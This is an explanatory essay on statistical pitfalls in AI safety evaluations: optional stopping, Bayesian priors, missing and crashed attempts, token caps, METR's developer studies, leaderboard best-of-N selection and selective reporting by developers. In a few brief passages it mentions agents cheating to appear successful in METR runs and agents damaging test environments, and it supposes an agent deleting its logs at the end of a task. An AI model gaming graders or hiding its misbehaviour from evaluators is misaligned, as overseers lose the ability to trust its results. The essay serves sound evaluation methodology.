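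Bayesians reply that the error rate describes what happens to an agent whose true rate is 5%, but the developer doesn't know the true rate and wants to know how likely it is that an agent that has just passed is safe. Jeffrey Rouder defended optional stopping on these grounds with simulations, which *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) repeats. De Heide and Grünwald generated 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses and stopped each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. Among data sets with given posterior odds, the hypotheses were true in about that proportion, so the posterior odds were calibrated despite the optional stopping.

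This kind of calibration holds only on average over the prior. The simulations drew the true values from the same prior the analysis used. When de Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the true effect at one value and used a standard default prior, the odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with optional stopping. The stated odds were then too high on average.

The uniform prior in the running example has the same weakness. Under this prior, most agents fail far more than 5% of the time, and such agents almost never pass. Real developers are more likely to submit agents near the limit. If half of the submitted agents have a true failure rate of 2% and half have a rate of exactly 5%, about 13% of those that pass are at the limit, even though the posterior probability of a rate that high was at most 5% each time an agent passed.

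### Does the Bayes factor solve the problem?

A second reply is to decide when to stop using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Ville's inequality then applies, as it did to the bet on a 1% failure rate, so the chance that the Bayes factor ever favours a false hypothesis over the true one by more than k to 1 is at most 1/k. Schultzberg and Frånberg therefore recommend Bayes factors to those who want to control false positives.

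Sanborn and Hills point out that the bound holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true and the true one specifies a single value. They illustrate the first condition with a coin that is supposed to land heads either 75% or 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor by three and each tail divides it by three. If the coin is actually fair, the Bayes factor wanders up and down without a trend, and an experimenter who keeps flipping can eventually reach any threshold in either direction.

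The second condition matters more for safety limits, because "5% or more" covers many rates. Suppose a developer compares the average probability of the data over all rates below 5% with the average over all rates above it, using a uniform prior within each range. Most rates above 5% are so high that even a short run without failures is very unlikely. The Bayes factor therefore exceeds 20 after only 14 attempts without a failure, and a developer who began with even odds would put the chance that the agent is within the limit above 95%. Yet an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% completes 14 attempts without a failure 49% of the time, almost ten times the 5% chance that the bound seems to allow. The bet on 1% avoids this problem because it compares 1% with the borderline rate of 5%.

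Sanborn and Hills accept that the Bayesian interpretation remains correct under any stopping rule, but object that an experimenter can use the rule to make a desired result more likely. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the analysis is for. A developer deciding what to believe about its own agent can reasonably ignore the stopping rule if its prior is sincere and well founded. An outsider reading the developer's announcement has to consider that the developer chose the prior, the stopping rule and when to publish.

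Drug regulators have taken the outsider's position without rejecting Bayesian methods. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers how to choose success criteria and evaluate a trial's operating characteristics, including how often its design leads to wrong conclusions. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) interprets the draft as setting a higher bar for evaluating a design in advance when the design uses Bayesian flexibility.

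### What a reader who distrusts the prior can accept

A prior can decide the result before the test begins. For example, a developer might start with the prior obtained by updating a uniform prior on 98 attempts without a failure. That prior has an average failure rate of 1% and gives a 99.4% probability that the rate is below 5%. In optstop, users can centre the prior on an earlier model's score, and Pilditch notes that this can lead to earlier stopping. Pilditch expects the data to override a wrong prior within about 10 to 20 tasks at moderate success rates, but when failures are rare, that many tasks may not produce any. Pilditch also acknowledges that the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly apply to optstop's model for individual tasks, whose prior changes with the data, though it does apply to the model for the whole group.

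A distrustful reader can still use the counts if the developer publishes all of them. Suppose a test run produces 4 failures in 200 attempts. This result is most probable if the true failure rate is 2%, and it is then about 11 times as probable as it would be at 5%. No prior can produce a larger Bayes factor against a rate of exactly 5%. A reader who initially gave that rate a 50% probability must therefore still give it at least 8%, whatever the developer believes and whatever rule ended the test run.

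The reader can also accept a Bayesian interval if someone has shown that it is reliable at every plausible true rate under the actual stopping rule. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, propose adjusting credible regions so that they contain the true value often enough, whatever that value is. They show that such a region also contains the true value often enough on average under any prior, while a region that works under one prior may fail under another. Their method doesn't by itself correct for optional stopping, so an evaluator would have to simulate the stopping rule as well.

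When testing stops once the estimate is precise enough, a score near 50% is usually credible if the interval width was set in advance and the tasks were run in random order. For a failure rate near zero, readers should ask for either a minimum number of attempts that does not depend on the results or a confidence sequence, which is valid regardless of the prior.

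## Results that are missing for a reason

Spending functions, bets and confidence sequences all treat the finished attempts as a fair sample of the whole test run, which is often wrong. An attempt may be missing for a reason connected with its result, for example because the task was hard or the agent broke something. The finished attempts then differ systematically from the missing ones. This can happen even if nobody deliberately leaves out results, which would be a separate problem.

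If a share m of the attempts is missing, then

overall failure rate = (1 − m) × rate among finished attempts + m × rate among missing attempts

Using the rate among finished attempts as the overall rate therefore gives an error of m, the share of attempts that are missing, times the difference between the rates for finished and missing attempts. If a quarter of the attempts are missing and the rates differ by 8 percentage points, the error is 2 points, which is a lot when the limit is 5%. Corrections for repeated looks don't remove this error, because looking did not cause it. Under optional stopping, every attempt is a fair draw, and the error comes from using the results to choose when to stop. Missing attempts can lead to a wrong answer even if a developer looks only once, at a time fixed in advance.

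### When the easy tasks finish first

Suppose 120 of the 200 tasks in the running example are short and 80 are long. The agent takes the forbidden action in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 11% of attempts at long ones. Its overall failure rate is (120 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.11) / 200 = 5%, which is the limit, so it should not pass. The table gives the average number of failures at each point in the test run.

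| Attempts finished | Short tasks first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 (1%) | 2.5 (5%) |
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 5 (5%) |
| 150 | 4.5 (3%) | 7.5 (5%) |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |

The developer uses the corrected two-look rule, which allows a pass after 100 attempts only if there are no failures. With the short tasks first, this happens 0.99^100 = 37% of the time, so the rule's risk of false reassurance is about 37%, although the developer designed it for 3%. The risk is even higher with the bet on a 1% failure rate. It requires 73 attempts with no failures, or 113 with one, and the agent has a 72% chance of achieving either before it reaches a long task. The bet's guarantee holds only if every attempt has at least a 5% chance of failure, which isn't true of the short tasks.

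Both methods work if the developer shuffles the tasks before starting. The first 100 will then include about 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. The chance of no failures among them is 0.6%, and the two-look rule's total risk falls to 2.7%.

Shuffling the queue is not enough if many attempts run at the same time. When all 200 start together, the short ones finish first whatever their place in the queue. The developer has to wait until the first 100 attempts in the shuffled queue have all finished, and set aside any attempts from further down the queue that finished sooner.

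If the order was not random, the developer can sometimes correct the score by weighting. Suppose 100 short tasks have finished with 1 failure and 20 long ones with 2. The raw failure rate is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. If the full test is 60% short tasks and 40% long ones, the weighted rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. This assumes that the finished long tasks resemble the unfinished ones. If the long tasks that finished first were also the easier ones, 4.6% is still too low. Weighting cannot correct the score when results are what statisticians call "missing not at random", which means that whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after accounting for everything on record.

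### Crashes, time limits and disputed grades

Evaluators often drop attempts that crashed, on the grounds that a crash is the fault of the equipment. But the agent may have caused it. Suppose an agent takes the forbidden action in 8% of attempts, and half of those attempts crash because the agent has damaged the test environment, compared with 2% of the others. The failure rate among the attempts that remain is

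0.04 / (0.04 + 0.92 × 0.98) = 4.2%.

Only about 6% of the attempts are missing, but that is enough to make an agent well over the limit appear to be within it. Running the attempts in random order doesn't prevent this, because these attempts are missing as a result of what the agent did.

Rerunning crashed attempts keeps every task in the score, but it can still distort the mix of outcomes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, set a 90-minute limit on each call to the model and reran every attempt that hit it. In the example, if the developer reruns each crashed attempt until one finishes, the observed failure rate is still 4.2%, because attempts in which the agent misbehaves are still the most likely to be lost.

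A cautious developer can count every missing attempt as a failure. In a typical test run of 200 attempts, this agent would have 8 recorded failures and 12 crashes, so its failure rate would be between 4% (if no crashes count as failures) and 10% (if they all do). That range is wide, but it requires no assumption about why the attempts crashed.

Weak computing equipment can also lower scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. That is larger than the margin between leading models on some leaderboards.

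Disputed grades cause a similar problem while they await review, for example when METR's reviewers are still checking attempts for cheating. Agents usually cheat to appear successful, so the flagged attempts are mostly apparent successes. An early score excludes them, though reviewers will later count many of them as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures made the time horizon about six times as long.

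Results can also be missing from the human side of the comparison. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to complete them, and it averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to account for the people who failed, which raised them by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Leaving out the failures therefore matters more for the claim that a model can do eight-hour tasks than for the claim that progress is fast. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

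### What token budgets cut off

When an attempt hits a token cap, it ends before anyone knows whether it would have succeeded. Evaluators normally record the task as unsolved, which is correct for that budget but can badly understate what the model can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The same cap therefore allows full attempts at short tasks but cuts off attempts at the longest ones first.

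Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also has a longer simulated attack, "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

The token cap has a large effect on time horizons. AISI defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's main definition. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on the narrow cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A low cap can therefore make progress look slower and each model look weaker.

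McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this matters on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. On the five benchmarks not about cybersecurity, they compared the budgets typical of published evaluations with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
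| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets there. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on both when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, extra tokens barely help even when the starting budget is tiny. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

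The scoring rule favours large budgets. An attempt counted as successful if any answer the model submitted was right, so a bigger budget could never lower the score. In half of the attempts, the model was also told after each answer whether it was correct, which a real user often cannot do. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Scores that count any correct answer are closer to what a determined attacker could extract than to what an ordinary user gets, which usually makes them more relevant to a test of dangerous capabilities.

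Performance did not always level off, even at the larger budgets. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score from a budget at which performance is still rising is only a lower bound, and treating it as the model's full ability gives false reassurance. A budget cap can also hide misbehaviour. If an agent deletes its logs only at the end of a long task, attempts that stop halfway will not show the deletion.

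METR checks after each test run whether the model had enough tokens. AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, and it is trying to define a minimum budget for each evaluation by finding the point where extra tokens stop helping models solve harder tasks.

### METR's developer study

In METR's second study of software developers, the participants influenced which results were missing. In the first study, in early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. It recruited 16 open-source developers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time.

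METR began a second study in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that the data gave "an unreliable signal" of how much AI tools were helping, but still included the estimates.

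| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include a slowdown, and many of the most relevant results are missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR (2026) thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Since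 pay and expectations changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

Most of this selection took place before METR assigned the tasks at random, so the comparison between tasks with and without AI could still be fair for the tasks that developers submitted. But those tasks no longer represented the developers' work. After the assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. That damages the comparison itself, because the two sets of finished tasks are no longer alike. METR judged this problem less severe, along with the difficulty of recording time when a developer works on something else while an agent runs.

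With more developers, the study would have had the same problems. Ten times as many tasks would have made the intervals about a third as wide, but the estimates would still have left out the tasks where people expected AI to help most.

METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saved. That is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and the first study found that developers' estimates of the time saved were badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, offers some support for METR's conclusion. It found a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it showed a larger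 difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

TFD also tried to estimate what the full set of tasks would have shown. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the observed range, which gave a saving of about 20%. There is little evidence that half were missing. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks. If each of them withheld a tenth of their work, only 3% to 5% of tasks would be missing. TFD acknowledges that no such calculation can truly correct for missing observations.

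### A good report of an abandoned study

METR's post gives each estimate with its interval, explains how results came to be missing, states the probable direction of the error and lists the smaller problems. It does not present the 18% figure as a striking reversal of METR's best-known result. METR also released the data, so TFD could check the overall figure within three weeks. Reporting the abandoned study this way is much better than dropping it quietly, because it lets readers disagree with METR's judgement.

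METR presented its results less carefully than it reasoned about them. It describes them as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign could suggest a slowdown. It reports the returning and new developers separately but gives no combined estimate, so the largest number on the page comes from ten people. It also wrote in a chart caption that AI "likely accelerated" developers, which is easier to remember than the qualifications around it. METR did not count the withheld tasks, though that count would have helped readers judge the bias more than the share of developers who withheld any.

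Readers soon misread the post in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts claiming that new research showed an 18% productivity boost. Two days after METR's announcement, the headline of *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (Moon, 2026) presented it as "hard data" against the idea that AI makes people faster. Less than two weeks later, on the same blog, the headline of *The AI Productivity Research Was Broken* (Moon, 2026) wrongly said that 30% to 50% of developers "Hid Their Best AI Work". The developers had only declined to let random assignment decide how they would do certain tasks.

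Others kept using the old result. In July 2026, five months after METR's update, Sina reported in a headline that AI coding reduces developers' efficiency by 19%. This is slightly wrong even for early 2025, because someone who takes 19% longer on each task completes about 16% less per hour.

METR has since tried a design in which participants could not withhold the task and did not have to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on speeding up the same program, which trains a model, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two AI models, it does not measure how much AI helps compared with none, which was the original question.

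### The long tasks missing from METR's suite

A test run can also be complete but lack the tasks needed to answer the question. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

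Five tasks are too few to locate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Even if a model solved all five, the exact 95% lower limit on its success rate at tasks of their length would be 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. Its horizon could be a little over 16 hours or many times longer. Repeating each task six times adds little. A longer testing window would not have helped much either, since the missing tasks did not exist, because each one is expensive to build and to time.

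Where tasks are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the curve that METR fits to the results. That curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The fit for longer tasks is mildly reassuring, but there are too few long tasks to check whether it continues beyond the upper end of the curve.

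The shortage continued in June, when METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and tests.

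METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The times people would need for the new tasks are estimates, so some of the uncertainty has moved from the models' results to those times.

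## Selective updating of results

A result can mislead even when every attempt has finished, because someone still decides what to do with it. Selective updating means rerunning, correcting or publishing results depending on whether they are welcome. Optional stopping concerns when a single test run ends, while selective updating concerns what happens to whole results afterwards. It has four main forms:

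- rerunning a test only after a bad result
- looking for grading errors only when the score is unwelcome
- publishing the best of several versions
- leaving an old result in place after the model has changed

Selective updating can happen without dishonesty. An engineer who sees a terrible score reasonably suspects a broken test, because tests often break, but may not question a good score that everyone was hoping for after months of safety training. A company has to release one of its candidate versions and naturally picks one that scored well. A small team may not have time to repeat every evaluation after every update.

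### Rerunning after a bad result

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer runs the test up to three times and keeps the first pass, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 49%.

With up to ten runs, it is 89%. The table applies the same calculation to the running example, in which the agent passes if it fails at most 4 of 200 attempts.

| True rate of the forbidden action | One test run | Up to two | Up to three |
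|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 4% | 9.5% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.7% |

A developer who can do three runs and discard the bad ones almost triples the risk of false reassurance, because the failures in those runs are discarded too. Suppose the agent fails 9 times in the first run, 11 times in the second and 4 times in the third. Taken alone, the third run passes, with a p-value of 0.026. All three runs together contain 24 failures in 600 attempts and do not pass, with a p-value of about 0.15.

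Reruns also lower the reported failure rate. If the agent's true rate is 2% and the developer replaces a failed first run with a second one, the published rate averages 1.6%.

These figures assume that the developer draws new tasks for each rerun. Luck helps less if the developer repeats the same tasks.

Some reruns are necessary, for instance when the test was misconfigured. Readers can judge a rerun by asking whether the developer would also have rerun the test if the same fault had come with a good score.

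### Looking for errors on one side

Suppose the agent takes the forbidden action in 10 of 200 attempts. The grader misses 4 of these and wrongly flags 4 harmless attempts, so it records 10 failures, which happens to be the right total. The developer is unhappy with 10, reviews the recorded failures, and correctly removes the 4 false ones. The score is now 6 failures, or 3% instead of the true 5%, because nobody reviewed the 190 recorded passes, which include the 4 missed failures.

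A developer that investigates only its bad scores also biases its average across evaluations. Suppose ten evaluations each have a true failure rate of 5%, but grading errors have raised five of the measured rates to 7% and lowered the other five to 3%. The average is still correct. If the developer checks only the five high rates and corrects them to 5%, the average falls to 4%. More generally, if grading errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, correcting only the unfavourable ones shifts the average by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the developer's favour.

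OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for new versions of two models, contains a mild case of selective updating. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm evaluation. OpenAI reported that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and promised to investigate the disparity. This was sensible, and OpenAI left the bad score in place, but the card describes no similar check for the favourable scores on health questions and factual accuracy.

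Choosing test questions by their results can also bias a comparison. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally able models and a test made up only of tasks that the first solved and the second failed. The first model would look far better. OpenAI built several of its evaluations around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gives a new model some advantage over the old ones even without real progress. This probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in accuracy, because its factual errors fell by roughly 60% both on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong and on two sets that OpenAI did not draw from flagged conversations.

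### The best of several versions

If a developer tests 27 versions of an agent, all with a true failure rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is slightly over half. The figure of 27 comes from a real case, which concerned popularity, not safety.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found none from academic laboratories.

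To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

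LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and it estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also points out that the intervals around 1052 and 1069 overlap, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many versions as it has capacity for.

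LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise. The interval around the lower score extends about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two such scores will often differ by 17 points. But a provider exploits this noise when it publishes the higher score. With a standard error of 11, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. That is twice LMArena's estimate, which assumes more votes and therefore less noise, but far below 100 points.

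The two sides also use "gain" to mean different things. If the versions really differ, private testing helps a provider find a better one, which LMArena considers a benefit. Only the part of the winner's score that comes from luck is an error. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model combines real differences with luck, so it can't settle the dispute.

LMArena argues that the luck fades as new users vote, but it fades slowly if the score still counts the private-testing votes used to choose the version. After 2,000 votes in private testing and 2,000 new ones, half of the initial luck remains. LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it planned to mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A provider that tested exactly 10 equally good versions would avoid the mark but could still expect about two thirds of the advantage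 it would get from testing 50.

The plans would make the practice more visible without ending it. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. In its reply, LMArena commits to neither. The April 2025 abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, named Meta as the provider that tested 27 versions, but the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference refers only to "one provider".

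### The winner's curse on a reused benchmark

Statisticians call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) explains that the winner is chosen partly because it was lucky on the test questions, so its accuracy on new questions is lower. The ranking may also be wrong. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that the declared winner was the best model at most 58% of the time on data modelled on a public leaderboard.

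Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied prompt tuning, in which software tries many sets of instructions for a model and keeps the ones that work best. They tuned eleven openly available models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets, for 176 combinations. They then tested each shortlist of prompts on separate questions and compared several ways of reporting the result. On average, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method.

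Their correction, SIREN, randomly splits the test questions into two halves, ten times over. In each split, one half sets a weight for every prompt on the shortlist and the other half supplies the scores, so that no question is used both to favour a prompt and to grade it. The weight of prompt k is

exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sᵢ),

where s is a prompt's score between 0 and 1 on the first half, and the sum covers the whole shortlist. SIREN averages the weighted scores over the ten splits. A further calculation gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the weights as well as in the scores. On average, SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

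That result makes SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. A prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer would normally deploy the best prompt, not a random one. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore exists because the winning prompt really is better than the shortlist average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can reflect the choice of rule as well as estimation error.

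Another method in the comparison picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, so a lucky choice doesn't inflate the score. The highest-score method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this one. This difference is a better estimate of the winner's curse in these experiments.

The choice of reference also affects the paper's finding about decisions. Reporting the highest score gave the same answer as the reference on whether tuning had helped in 109 of the 176 combinations, compared with 167 for SIREN. In one of the disagreements, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics without tuning. Its best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, but the reference value was 19.3%, so the apparent gain counts as an error. Yet prompts chosen on one half of the questions scored 21.1% on the other half, so a developer who deployed the best prompt would probably have got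 a higher score than without tuning.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which examines randomised experiments, argues that the winner's curse has several definitions and that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. A developer choosing which version of an agent to release usually wants to know how the chosen version will behave. In that case, the simplest correction is to test that version once more, on tasks not used to choose it, and to publish the new score whatever it is.

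### What an earlier version's result can support

An old result misleads readers who assume that it describes the current model. Suppose each update is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's true failure rate by one percentage point, and the developer measures the rate perfectly but publishes it only when it is a new low. On average, after four updates, the true rate is unchanged but the latest published rate is about 1.2 points too low.

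OpenAI's August card is fairly clear about versions. It labels models by month of release because the July versions remained in use in some products under the same names. It also says that the cybersecurity results come from "near-final, representative checkpoints", and that OpenAI added no new training aimed at cyber capabilities after those checkpoints. This makes a large jump in hacking ability less likely, although general training can also improve that ability.

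OpenAI did not run its tests of whether GPT-5.6 could speed up AI research. It predicted that the August version of Sol would be below the threshold because the July version had been, and the two versions performed similarly on several intelligence evaluations. OpenAI had a stronger reason for skipping a test of virus design. Two of three related tests were already below their thresholds, so under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the overall result.

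Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Figures in three sections said "Mythos" where they should have said "Fable", and Anthropic corrected them two days after publication.

Outside testers may have yet another version of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards. Removing safeguards is a good way to find out what a model can do, but the results can't show how often the released product would refuse a dangerous request.

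If an early version of a model could do something dangerous, the developer should assume that the final version can too until a new test shows otherwise. If the early version couldn't, that is weaker evidence about the final version, because further training may add the ability, as it may have done when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved AISI's "Cooling Tower". Even a positive finding doesn't always carry over. In one simulated attack that required getting past a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, although each model had 16 attempts and needed to succeed only once.

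Rates of misbehaviour carry over least well from one model version to the next. On OpenAI's test of requests for severe biological harm, unsafe responses fell from 5.7% for the July version of Sol to 4.6% for the August version. On requests that could serve good or harmful purposes, they fell from 8.9% to 5.5%. OpenAI describes the two versions as on par and doesn't give the number of prompts, so some of the change may be noise. Still, if the safety limit on the first test were 5%, the July version would fail and the August version would pass.

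A short test of the final version detects a large change more reliably than a small one. If an agent's failure rate has risen to 20%, a test of 20 attempts will include at least one failure 99% of the time. If it has risen to 5%, that happens only 64% of the time.

### Pages that change

System cards describe a model at launch. OpenAI created a web page of results to supplement them, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported its promise to update the page periodically. A May 2025 copy of the page, *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), has a single "last updated" date for the whole page and no log of changes in its text. A reader who returned later and found a different score could not tell from such a page whether OpenAI had changed the model, the grader or the questions.

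OpenAI's August card has a related weakness. Its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that they may differ from the scores at launch. Using current versions fairly represents what customers were using before the update. But to see how an older model has changed since its release, a reader has to find its original card, and the two sets of scores are comparable only if OpenAI has not changed the test.

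Older documents can also become harder to find. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded that OpenAI's safety page lost several links to system cards and technical reports on 5 September 2026 and gained a "Load more" button. The button may lead to the missing links, and ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity. In June, it had recorded the removal of three sentences about feedback and testing, which did not materially change the company's commitments. Readers had to rely on an outsider to notice these changes, though neither is evidence that OpenAI hid a bad result.

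Anthropic's changelog is better because it dates each group of corrections and often gives the old wording. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed the risk from misaligned behaviour in its summary from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. It also admitted that the runs behind its published scores did not yet include a grading change it had described. When it released the 5.1 versions of the two models, Anthropic raised the risk to "low" again and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers can therefore tell a corrected mistake from a change of judgement. One entry is less informative, mentioning only a "minor error" in the description of a figure without giving the old text.

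Many models have no published result to update. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only 9 of those (1.1% of all releases) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have tested those models privately, and the report has no equivalent count for American companies, so the figures don't show which country's developers test more. But with so few results published, outsiders can't tell whether those results are typical.

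### Logging runs and keeping old values

A complete log of test runs removes most of the advantage of rerunning a test until the result is favorable. Before each run, the developer records the model version, the tasks, the settings and the planned number of attempts. The entry stays in the log even if the run crashes or the developer abandons it. Readers can then count the runs and combine their results.

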